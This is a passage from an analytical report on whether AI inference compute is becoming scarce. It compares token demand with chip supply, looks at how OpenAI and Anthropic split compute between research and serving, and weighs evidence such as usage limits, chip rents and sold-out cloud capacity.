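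Agents make this problem worse. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion, but that agents were mostly rereading text. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context in each of 50 steps. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the last, for a total of about 2.5 million, although only 100,000 are new. If it works for 100 steps, the total rises to about 10 million, so doubling the new text roughly quadruples the number of tokens counted.

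Other weaknesses push the estimate in the opposite direction. Token counts record only what providers served, so they miss requests that a quota blocked or that users gave up on, and they understate demand if there is already a shortage. Prices have also fallen. GPT-4o cost a sixth to a quarter of what GPT-4 had cost at launch, and some of the growth in use is a response to such cuts. The tenfold growth therefore doesn't measure growth at constant prices, which the middle version of the bottleneck claim concerns.

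### Estimating demand from heavy users

Epoch AI also tried to estimate potential demand by assuming that programmers everywhere would use AI as heavily as those at two large companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At 25 input tokens for every output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some engineers at Apple reportedly may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 5 million output tokens at the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million at the price of Kimi K2.6.

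The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. Applying the Meta and Apple figures to them gives between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

Demand at the top of that range is hard to believe at current prices. If 14 million people each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, the total would be about $1 trillion a year, or $75,000 per person, which is more than many of the world's programmers earn. Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $105 billion. The Apple figure is also a spending limit, not a record of use. The Meta figure is more reliable because it records actual use and includes staff who are not engineers. But Meta's employees don't pay for their own tokens, and most firms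 have less money to spend on them.

Usage can still grow very quickly where cost is no obstacle. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth must slow soon. Because these researchers work at the company that makes the model, their use is better evidence of how much an expert can find for agents to do than of what customers would pay for.

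### How many agents the chips could run

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI approached the question from the supply side, asking how many agents the chips could run and whether there would be enough work for them. The method, summarised in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from projected shipments of HBM from 2025 through 2027, because memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It converts the memory into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model.

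The result is 30 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. Because they work through nights and weekends, they would put in as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Hours are a crude measure of work, since agents can be much faster than people and their output varies in quality.

The number of agents that chips can support depends heavily on the model. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 3.4-fold growth a year, adding enough chips to make up that difference would take about three years.

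Li and Bye then compare the agents' potential revenue with likely sales. Revenue at the leading developers has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If just 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, the agents would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. On these assumptions, the supply of agents would exceed demand, which is nearly the opposite of what Epoch AI expected in May.

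The conclusions differ mainly because the May study measured demand in tokens, which were growing tenfold, and the autumn study measured it in revenue, which was growing fivefold. Revenue is better evidence of what people will pay for, but it misses customers whom providers could not serve. The autumn estimate also assumes that data centres are ready for the chips, and Li and Bye acknowledge that construction delays could slow the chips' deployment. If supply exceeded demand at current prices, providers would probably cut prices until customers found uses for more of the agents.

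### Calculating a crossing date

If supply starts at S and grows g-fold a year, and demand starts at D and grows h-fold, they become equal after this many years:

t = ln(S ÷ D) ÷ ln(h ÷ g)

Suppose supply is 6 billion output tokens per second, Epoch AI's figure for 25,000-token inputs, and demand is 1 billion and grows tenfold a year. With supply growing 3.4-fold, t = ln 6 ÷ ln 2.94, or about 1.7 years. With supply growing 4.6-fold, it is about 2.3 years. The table shows how the answer changes across the range of demand estimates:

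| Demand at the start (output tokens per second) | Supply grows 2.6-fold | Supply grows 3.4-fold | Supply grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 billion | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 4 billion | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |

The top row is the low end of the range for programmers, and also roughly what Exponential View's world total comes to if one token in 26 is output.

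The result also depends on the starting date, because the supply figure is for the end of 2025 and the estimates of demand come from spring 2026. If both applied to the end of 2025, demand would catch up with supply 1.7 years later, in the late summer of 2027. If demand was 1 billion in May 2026, when supply had grown to nearly 10 billion, it would catch up in the summer of 2028.

Errors in the starting values have little effect on the crossing date. If supply grows 3.4-fold a year but providers can use only half their chips for serving, the crossing comes about eight months earlier. Errors in the growth of demand matter much more. If demand grows fivefold a year, like revenue, the crossing is 4.6 years away with supply growing 3.4-fold and more than 20 years away with supply growing 4.6-fold. No trend in this field is likely to last 20 years.

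### The falling cost of a given performance

The calculation assumes that people keep using a model of the same size, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Stewart reports that Epoch AI researchers David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about 47% per quarter over the past three years, or roughly 13-fold a year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08). The rate depends on the task. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year for different levels of performance.

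Better chips explain only a small part of this fall in price. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, the remaining fall is eight- to ninefold, and it must come from smaller models, better training, more efficient software or lower profit margins. If none of it comes from lower margins, the amount of work of a fixed quality that existing chips can do grows eight- to ninefold a year. With raw compute also growing 2.6-fold a year, total capacity grows more than twentyfold. Demand growing tenfold a year would then never catch up with supply.

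This is the best argument against expecting a general shortage, and the token counts give it some support. Served tokens have been growing about three times as fast as the capacity to serve a fixed model, as one would expect if much of the usage had shifted to models that need less compute.

However, cheaper AI also creates new uses. A firm that once had a model review only its most important contracts might have it review all of them several times. If a task takes a ninth of the compute it used to, but people run it twenty times as often, it needs more than twice as many chips. Total spending on AI has risen about fivefold a year even though the cost of a given level of performance has fallen. This doesn't show that lower costs caused the growth, because newer models can also do work that earlier models could not do at any price.

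Many users may also prefer a better model to last year's performance at a lower price. One early mistake can ruin a task that takes an agent hours, so a slightly more reliable model may be worth several times the price. Customers who always move to the best model gain little from the 13-fold fall, since the new model may need at least as much compute per token as the old one.

A forecast should therefore treat the two kinds of use separately. For work that an older model does well enough, capacity is growing so fast that a lasting shortage is unlikely unless use grows more than twentyfold a year. For agents that need the best available model, the crossing date is a better guide, though still a rough one. Published token counts combine the two kinds of use, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the tenfold growth.

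## Finding out how compute is split between research and serving

The weak version of the claim, that inference uses more compute than training, should be the easiest to test because it doesn't require an estimate of unmet demand. But the answer can depend on whether one counts a single model or a whole company. A popular model can use more compute for inference than for training, even if the company that made it uses more for training overall because it is always working on the next model.

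### When serving overtakes one training run

At 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token served, serving overtakes a training run after three times the training tokens. Take a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.6, and suppose its developer used 15 trillion training tokens:

training run = 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

serving = 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion operations per token

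break-even = 2.9 × 10^24 ÷ 64 billion = 45 trillion tokens

At a billion tokens per second, slightly less than the rate Google reported across all its products, the model would process 45 trillion tokens in 12.5 hours. After a year at that rate, serving would have taken about 700 times as many operations as the training run.

A run of this size is a tiny part of what a leading developer does with its chips, so this supports the weak version less strongly than it seems to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At their full rated speed, those chips could do the run in about 14 minutes. Real training is several times slower, and the best models take much larger runs, but a developer clearly has room for much more than one final run.

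Much research compute goes to experiments, in which researchers test ideas on smaller models before committing to a large run. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other developers show the same pattern. Some compute also goes to runs that fail. If experiments and failed runs took nine times as much compute as the final run, the break-even point would rise tenfold to 450 trillion tokens, which would take a little over five days to serve at a billion tokens per second.

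The time that chips spend waiting for data during decode has the opposite effect, raising serving's share of chip time. In the worked example of a GB200 rack with 100 users, decode took 0.92 seconds but needed the processors for at most 0.05 seconds, or about 5% of the time. If training keeps the processors busy 40% of the time, each output token takes eight times as much chip time, relative to training, as the operation count suggests, and serving has used more chip time than the training run after about 5.6 trillion output tokens. A provider with larger batches would waste much less chip time.

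For a heavily used model, these corrections move the break-even point by hours or days, so serving soon takes more compute than training did. A model that few people use may never reach that point. In either case, the calculation doesn't show how a company divides its chips, because the developer is already using compute on a model's successor by the time the model passes its break-even point.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spent in 2025

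In principle, company accounts cover all of this work. Epoch AI put together a breakdown of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 from reports in The Information, a technology news outlet. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI takes to mean all research compute. The outlet also reported a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion as the cost of delivering the service. Epoch AI treats all of that as inference compute. On these figures, research took about 60% of compute spending and serving about 40%.

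The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, the same amount Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This match is weak evidence because all the figures come from the same outlet. Anthropic's later stock market filing is a better check on the total. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives the filing's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025 as $4.4 billion. A full-year total of $6.8 billion would require $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which fits between about $2.0 billion in the third quarter and $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The split between research and serving is less certain than the total, because the cost of delivering a service can include things other than compute.

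OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that research took more than half of this spending in 2024, and that research and serving each took roughly half in 2025. OpenAI's spending on serving therefore grew faster than its spending on research, rising from less than $3.4 billion to about $8 billion.

The comparison between the two companies depends on who pays for the chips. Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, so the figures above exclude it. A high estimate is that this compute was equal to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, and including that much would raise serving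 from 50% to 60% of the compute associated with OpenAI.

### How Epoch AI estimates the size of each fleet

Spending is an imperfect measure of compute, because companies pay different prices for similar chips. The AI Chip Users data therefore estimate the number of H100-equivalents that each of the five leading developers could use, whoever owned them. The estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
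|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, and divides the added power by what each type of server draws. As a check, it also estimated the number of chips from the $16.3 billion of cloud spending and the going rental price of a chip, and got 1.64 million, very close to the first result.

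The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, or about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42% as large as OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or it may pay less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have wide ranges because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips, and outsiders have to guess how many the labs get.

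None of these totals measures serving capacity. Even the estimate of OpenAI's split covers the whole year, not the chips running on 31 December.

### Anthropic's 2026 filing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement American companies file before selling shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. These accounts are much more reliable than leaks about total spending, but less helpful on how compute is split between research and serving.

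Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra reports that it was $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone. Both figures cover research and serving combined.

Anthropic's spending on compute has fallen sharply relative to its revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter figures work out at 58 cents, and Anthropic blamed most of the fall in its margin on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Much of the 48 cents paid for research, so it is not the cost of serving a dollar's worth of tokens.

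One report, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), does give a split. It puts Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served in the first half of the year at $2.4 billion, and its computing and infrastructure costs for research and development at $9.7 billion. The $9.7 billion figure can't be right as described, because it is larger than Anthropic's whole compute expense for the same six months. It probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.

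The $2.4 billion could still be correct. If it was all compute, and everything else in the $8.945 billion was research, then research took about $6.5 billion, or 73%, and serving took 27%. The true share could be lower, because cost of revenue often includes items such as customer support, or higher, because a company may record the compute for its free users somewhere else. With that caution, the estimates for the two companies are:

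| Developer and period | Total compute | Research | Serving | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | more than half | less than half | under 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | about 40% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | about $6.5 billion | about $2.4 billion | about 27% |

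The last row is surprising because serving's share of Anthropic's compute seems to have fallen while the company's revenue grew fourteenfold, the reverse of what one would expect if inference were crowding out training. Kahn reports that cost of revenue had risen 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of compute expense at the time. These figures would also mean that a dollar of serving costs brought in nearly $7 of revenue, up from little more than $1 a year before. Better chips, more efficient software and demand for expensive models could explain a large improvement, but this one is so large that a change in accounting may also be involved.

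None of these rows supports the weak version for a leading developer. OpenAI in 2025 comes closest, but it passes half only if Microsoft's chips are included. The two Chinese developers in Epoch AI's breakdown, Minimax and Z.ai, put an even larger share of their compute spending into research than Anthropic did.

### Could two thirds of the world's compute still be inference?

The common claim that two thirds of all AI compute now goes to inference dates back at least to November 2025, when the consulting firm Deloitte forecast that share for 2026. Deloitte put the share at a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Some people cite the forecast as a measurement.

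The forecast covers all AI chips, though, and the developers above have only some of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five leading developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The later estimates in the AI Chip Users data add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of those were running, and the five developers had 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about half.

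A weighted average shows what the other chips would have to be doing:

world serving share = (leading developers' share of chips × their serving share) + (everyone else's share of chips × their serving share)

If the leading developers had 38% of the chips and used half of them for serving, they used 19% of all chips for serving. For inference to use two thirds of all chips, everyone else would have had to devote about 77% of theirs to it. If the leading developers used only 40% of their chips for serving, as Anthropic did in 2025, everyone else would have needed to use about 83% of theirs for inference.

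Those numbers are high but not absurd. Cloud companies that host open-weight models use their chips almost entirely to serve them. A large part of the remaining compute runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that these systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. But many smaller developers are training their own models, as are companies in fields such as biology and robotics. Nobody seems to have measured the mix, so the two-thirds figure is possible but not well supported.

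Even if it is right, it is weak evidence about the chips that run chatbots and agents. A chip that ranks Instagram posts is doing inference, but it is not answering coding requests, and Meta would lose advertising income if it moved the chip to that work.

The two facts may also become harder to reconcile as OpenAI and Anthropic gain a larger share of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with a fifth of the total and grow 33% faster than it reach about 80% within five years. If the leading developers held more than two thirds of the world's compute and split it evenly between research and serving, less than two thirds of the total would go to serving, even if everyone else used all of their compute for inference.

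### Research that consists of inference

The calculation so far has counted all inference as serving customers, but developers now also run inference for their own purposes, mainly reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems, using ordinary inference. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

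The usual formulas give a rough estimate of inference's share of the work. Writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every token the model writes, inference is a quarter of the total. If the developer keeps only the best quarter of the attempts, the model writes four tokens for each one it learns from, so inference takes 8 operations for every 6 of training, or 57% of the total. Its share of chip time is probably higher still, because decode uses the processors inefficiently.

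All of this counts as training under Ord's distinction, but someone looking only at what the chips were doing would record most of it as inference.

Developers' own use of agents also makes research and serving harder to separate. When a researcher asks a coding agent to set up an experiment, the request may run on the same chips and model as a customer's request, but the compute it uses should count as research. The amounts were fairly small as of spring 2026. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 23 million per second, which is 2% of what Google reported processing. The amounts may not stay small if use by researchers keeps growing as fast as it recently did at OpenAI.

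This is another way both statements could be true. Suppose that half of Anthropic's $4.1 billion of research compute in 2025 went to reinforcement learning attempts and internal agents. About 70% of its compute would then have been running inference, although only 40% was serving customers. The half is hypothetical, and developers don't publish the real figure. Anyone stating inference's share of compute therefore needs to specify whether they are counting all inference or only inference for customers.

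### How a developer should divide its chips

By a standard economic argument, a developer should move chips between research and serving until the last chip earns as much in either use. A chip used for serving earns money from customers now, while one used for research may improve the next model and so earn money later. Each chip added to either use earns less than the one before, because the developer serves the best-paying customers and runs the most promising experiments first. The developer therefore loses money if it keeps a chip in research that would earn more serving a waiting customer.

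Whether a developer would earn more by moving compute from research to serving depends on what one more serving chip would bring in, which can be very different from the average. Anthropic spent most of its compute on research, which could make sense even if it did earn nearly $7 for each dollar of serving costs. Another serving chip earns nothing when every customer already gets all the tokens they want at the current price. When customers are waiting, a developer that sets quotas to protect research compute presumably expects the research to be worth more than those customers would have paid. It could be wrong, because the value of an experiment is less certain than a customer's payment.

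Epoch AI argued more specifically in 2024 that a developer should spend roughly equal amounts on training and inference. The argument starts from the fact that each can partly replace the other, as in small models trained for a long time and in reasoning models. If the exchange is proportional, doubling training compute lets the developer halve serving compute with no loss of quality.

A developer that spends $2 billion on training and $8 billion on serving could then double training to $4 billion and cut serving to $4 billion, which lowers the total from $10 billion to $8 billion. Doubling training again to $8 billion would cut serving to $2 billion and return the total to $10 billion. The total is lowest when the two are equal. If doubling training saved only a quarter of serving compute, the total would be lowest with more spent on serving than on training.

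OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 fits this argument, and Anthropic's was close, though this may be partly coincidence. The argument is about the cheapest way to deliver a given quality of answer to a given number of users. Developers have two reasons to devote more compute to research than the rule suggests: they are racing to release better models than their competitors, and most of their research compute goes to experiments whose results may help several later models. If the 2026 figures for Anthropic are even roughly right, it has been devoting more to research than the rule suggests.

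Chips don't move freely between research and serving. A large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips in one place, while serving can be spread over many sites. A developer may also have no control over the chips that a cloud company uses to sell the developer's models, as Epoch AI points out, and so be unable to reassign them to research. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work across its Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. That should make it easier to move chips between uses, though the software's main purposes are to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier.

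"Inference rather than training" is therefore a poor description of what is scarce. Anthropic warns in its S-1, as quoted by Forlini, that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on access to compute, which it treats as one resource. When a leading developer runs short, it is short of chips for both uses, and its customers get whatever compute it decides not to use for research. At the apparent split of early 2026, moving a tenth of Anthropic's research compute to serving would have raised its serving compute by about 27%, if the chips suited the work. The phrase is more accurate for companies that only host other developers' models.

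## Recognising a capacity shortage

The middle version is true if people who would pay the current price can't get all the tokens they want. Developers decide how many of their chips serve customers, so testing this requires looking at what happens when customers try to buy. Companies don't publish how many requests they turn away, so outsiders rely on indirect signs such as usage limits, closed sign-ups, slow service, rising chip rents and sold-out contracts. Each of these can also have causes other than a chip shortage.

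### Usage limits on flat-rate plans

Most of the limits that made the news applied to subscriptions with a flat monthly fee. Extra tokens cost these subscribers nothing, so a few use enormous amounts. The provider then needs a limit even if many of its chips are idle.

Anthropic's weekly limits of 2025 show how hard it is to separate the motives for limiting use. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that from 28 August it would cap subscribers' weekly use of its Claude models, in addition to an existing five-hour cap. It expected the new cap to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In a post reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), Anthropic mentioned a user who consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. It also blamed people who shared accounts or resold access, in a statement to VentureBeat, and told subscribers that round-the-clock use was affecting capacity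 for everyone.

Only the strain on capacity would count as a shortage. Subscribers who reached the weekly cap lost their discount but could still buy tokens at the standard API rate, the price per token that Anthropic charges software developers. The cap therefore seems to have been mainly a price rise for the heaviest users, although Anthropic was also having reliability problems that summer. The cap was still in force in March 2026.

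### Peak-hour limits and outages

Usage limits that change with the time of day are better evidence of a shortage than constant limits. A chip shortage matters most when most customers are at work, whereas a reseller costs a provider about as much at midnight as at noon.

From 13 to 28 March 2026, Anthropic doubled subscribers' five-hour usage allowance outside the busiest six hours of each weekday, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). In late March it made the allowance run out faster during those six hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports an Anthropic employee's estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. The weekly cap stayed the same, so the change encouraged people to work at other hours without reducing how much they could use in a week.

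Anthropic apparently had too few chips for about 30 of the 168 hours in a week and spare chips in many of the others. According to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars*, Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, so it may have used the spare chips for that.

Anthropic's service was also unreliable. Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, puts the availability of its core services at around 99.1%, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Overload can cause outages, but so can faulty software, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic has many opportunities to introduce faults. Outages that follow the daily rise and fall in use are better evidence of a capacity shortage than a yearly average.

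Slower replies are harder to interpret because a provider can slow everyone down by putting more users in each batch without telling them. Users then get a worse product at the same price, but the decline doesn't show up as a quota or a refusal.

The end of the peak-hour limits is stronger evidence about their cause than anything Anthropic said when it introduced them. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. The same day it removed the peak-hour reduction for its coding agent, Claude Code, and doubled the five-hour limits. It also raised the limits on API use of its Opus models. API customers pay for every token, so the old limits had probably prevented some use that customers would have paid full price for. Competition may also have contributed, since OpenAI had responded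 to Anthropic's peak-hour limits by promising to double its own limits.

### Surges, closed sign-ups and closed products

OpenAI had a short but clear shortage in March 2025, when ChatGPT's new image generator became a craze. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* that the company was introducing temporary limits. NE Herald (2025) reported that free users also had access by 1 April, but that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of slow service and delayed releases.

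The delays suggest that the extra capacity came from chips used for training and experiments. In *We Do Not Have Enough Compute*, the analyst Weinbach (2025) argued that OpenAI was moving such chips to serving users, to the detriment of later products, and reported that xAI had done the same when Grok 3 became popular in India.

A pause in sign-ups looks like an even clearer admission of a shortage, because the provider is turning away paying customers. In April 2026 GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to most individual plans for Copilot, its coding assistant. It also tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the cheaper Pro plan. GitHub said that agents, often running in parallel for long periods, used far more compute than the plans were designed to support.

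In explaining its usage limits, GitHub separates two problems that other companies tend to blur. Its session limits prevent overload at peak times, which is a capacity problem. Its weekly limits control long-running requests that become too expensive, which is a pricing problem that more chips would not solve. GitHub said a handful of requests could now cost more than the price of the whole plan.

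GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced that sign-ups would gradually resume from 17 June, with new options to upgrade or pay for additional use. GitHub may have obtained more chips, but the change in terms suggests that subscribers who cost the company more than they paid were a large part of the problem.

The closure of OpenAI's video app, Sora, is weaker evidence of a shortage. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, and its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) mentioned growing demand for compute. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of compute, but also that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (2026) reports that Sora earned too little to justify that compute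 and had fallen behind competing video models.

OpenAI would have had good reason to close Sora even with plenty of chips. The closure fits with a remark by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, quoted by the investor Tunguz (2026), that the company was making "very tough trades" because it lacked compute. This is scarcity in the ordinary economic sense, in which using a chip for one product means giving up another. Scarcity of this kind doesn't show that Sora's customers were waiting for capacity.

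### Google's cap on Meta

The best single piece of evidence for the middle version is a Financial Times report of 28 June 2026 that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it couldn't provide as much capacity as Meta, a very rich customer, wanted. According to a summary of the report, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), the limits affected several Google clients but hit Meta particularly hard. Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and continued moving work to its own model, Muse Spark. *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) adds that some Meta projects were delayed.

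Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and scams automatically, because Gemini did this better than Meta's own Llama models. A shortage at one company can therefore affect safety work at another. But the project delays don't prove that more scams reached Meta's users, and Muse Spark may have taken over much of the work.

The reports rest on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. A real shortage is a more likely reason for Google to limit Meta's access than the rivalry between them, because Google also limited other clients and was paying SpaceX for extra computing capacity. It is less clear that Meta was offering the list price, since large customers often negotiate discounts. Google may also have had customers who would pay more for the same chips.

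### What chip rents can show

Many companies rent AI chips by the hour, so rents are a sign of scarcity that doesn't depend on what a provider tells its subscribers. They rose steeply in 2026:

| Date | Chip and measure | Rent per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early March 2026 | B200, Ornn index | $2.31 |
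| Late April 2026 | B200, Ornn index | $4.95 |
| 8 November 2026 | B200, Ornn index | about $9.95 |
| 23 November 2026 | B200, Ornn index | $9.07 |

The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a survey of more than a hundred buyers and sellers. Ornn publishes an index of rental deals, and the spring B200 figures come from a post by Tunguz. The November figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news report reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026). In that report, the fall from the peak is 8.8%.

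The size of the price increase depends heavily on the chip, the contract and the starting week. SemiAnalysis' figures amount to a rise of almost 40% in five months, while Ornn's B200 index rose 114% in six weeks. The Decoder calculated a rise of only 48% in the same index over two months, starting from $2.75 in February, before a dip. In July the podcaster Dwarkesh put the rise in spot prices since February at more than 40%. Figures from different indexes are also hard to compare. In the table, for example, a B200 was slightly cheaper in early March than the much less capable H100.

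Listed prices are less reliable than prices in actual deals. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median listed rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. But each median covers whatever chips providers listed that month, so it can rise just because they added more expensive models. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average that combines public prices with surveys of contracts and is designed to resist such jumps.

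Rental prices for chips can stay flat during a shortage. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips, which customers rent without a long commitment, usually set a price and leave it unchanged for months. When demand rises, the chips sell out before the price goes up. In spring 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had some refused to give it up. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 Hopper chips had none available. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, so it sees many deals but also benefits from interest in the market.

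Rents can also rise without any increase in demand. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices in early 2026 by more than memory costs had risen, and that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Chips were scarcer partly because fewer were coming into service.

Rents also don't always match what cloud companies report. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, Tunguz (2026) pointed out in August that the big cloud companies had all just reported capacity shortages, while B200 spot rents had stayed flat. Most chips are on long contracts, and only the rest reach the spot market. A cloud company can therefore be short of chips for its largest customers while rents for small, short deals hardly move.

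Higher rents don't necessarily make tokens more expensive for users either. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. More efficient models or lower profit margins could explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a provider turning away many full-price customers would have little reason to halve its prices, so the price drop is some of the best evidence against a general shortage of tokens in late 2026.

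### What "sold out" means

On 23 October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that its cloud business, AWS, had largely sold out of capacity through 2027 and had sold a good part of 2028, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). He was referring to large commitments. In the fuller quotation in The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*, he said Amazon had sold "all the big chunks" but always kept some capacity for on-demand customers and for Bedrock, its service for using AI models.

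A company that wants a few million tokens from Bedrock may therefore have no trouble, while one that wants 20,000 chips next year has to go elsewhere. But some small customers also had trouble. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that some engineers had difficulty getting even ordinary on-demand servers from AWS and described similar problems at other providers. These accounts are anecdotal, but they describe failed attempts to buy at the posted price, which the middle version predicts.

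Order books can exaggerate demand. A start-up that needs 1,000 chips may ask five cloud companies for them, and each may count the request. Signed contracts are more reliable because they cost money to break, so Jassy's October statement is stronger evidence than his July one. In July, he said Amazon could not meet all its demand for 2026 even after raising planned spending to $220 billion (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). He was also justifying that spending to investors.

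Two companies can also count the same chips as sold, even when every contract is genuine. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a large cloud company rents a cluster from a smaller one and then rents it on to an AI developer, so the same cluster could appear in both cloud companies' order books. Some customers had also divided up their rented clusters and sublet the parts, which means those chips count as sold even though they are still available to rent.

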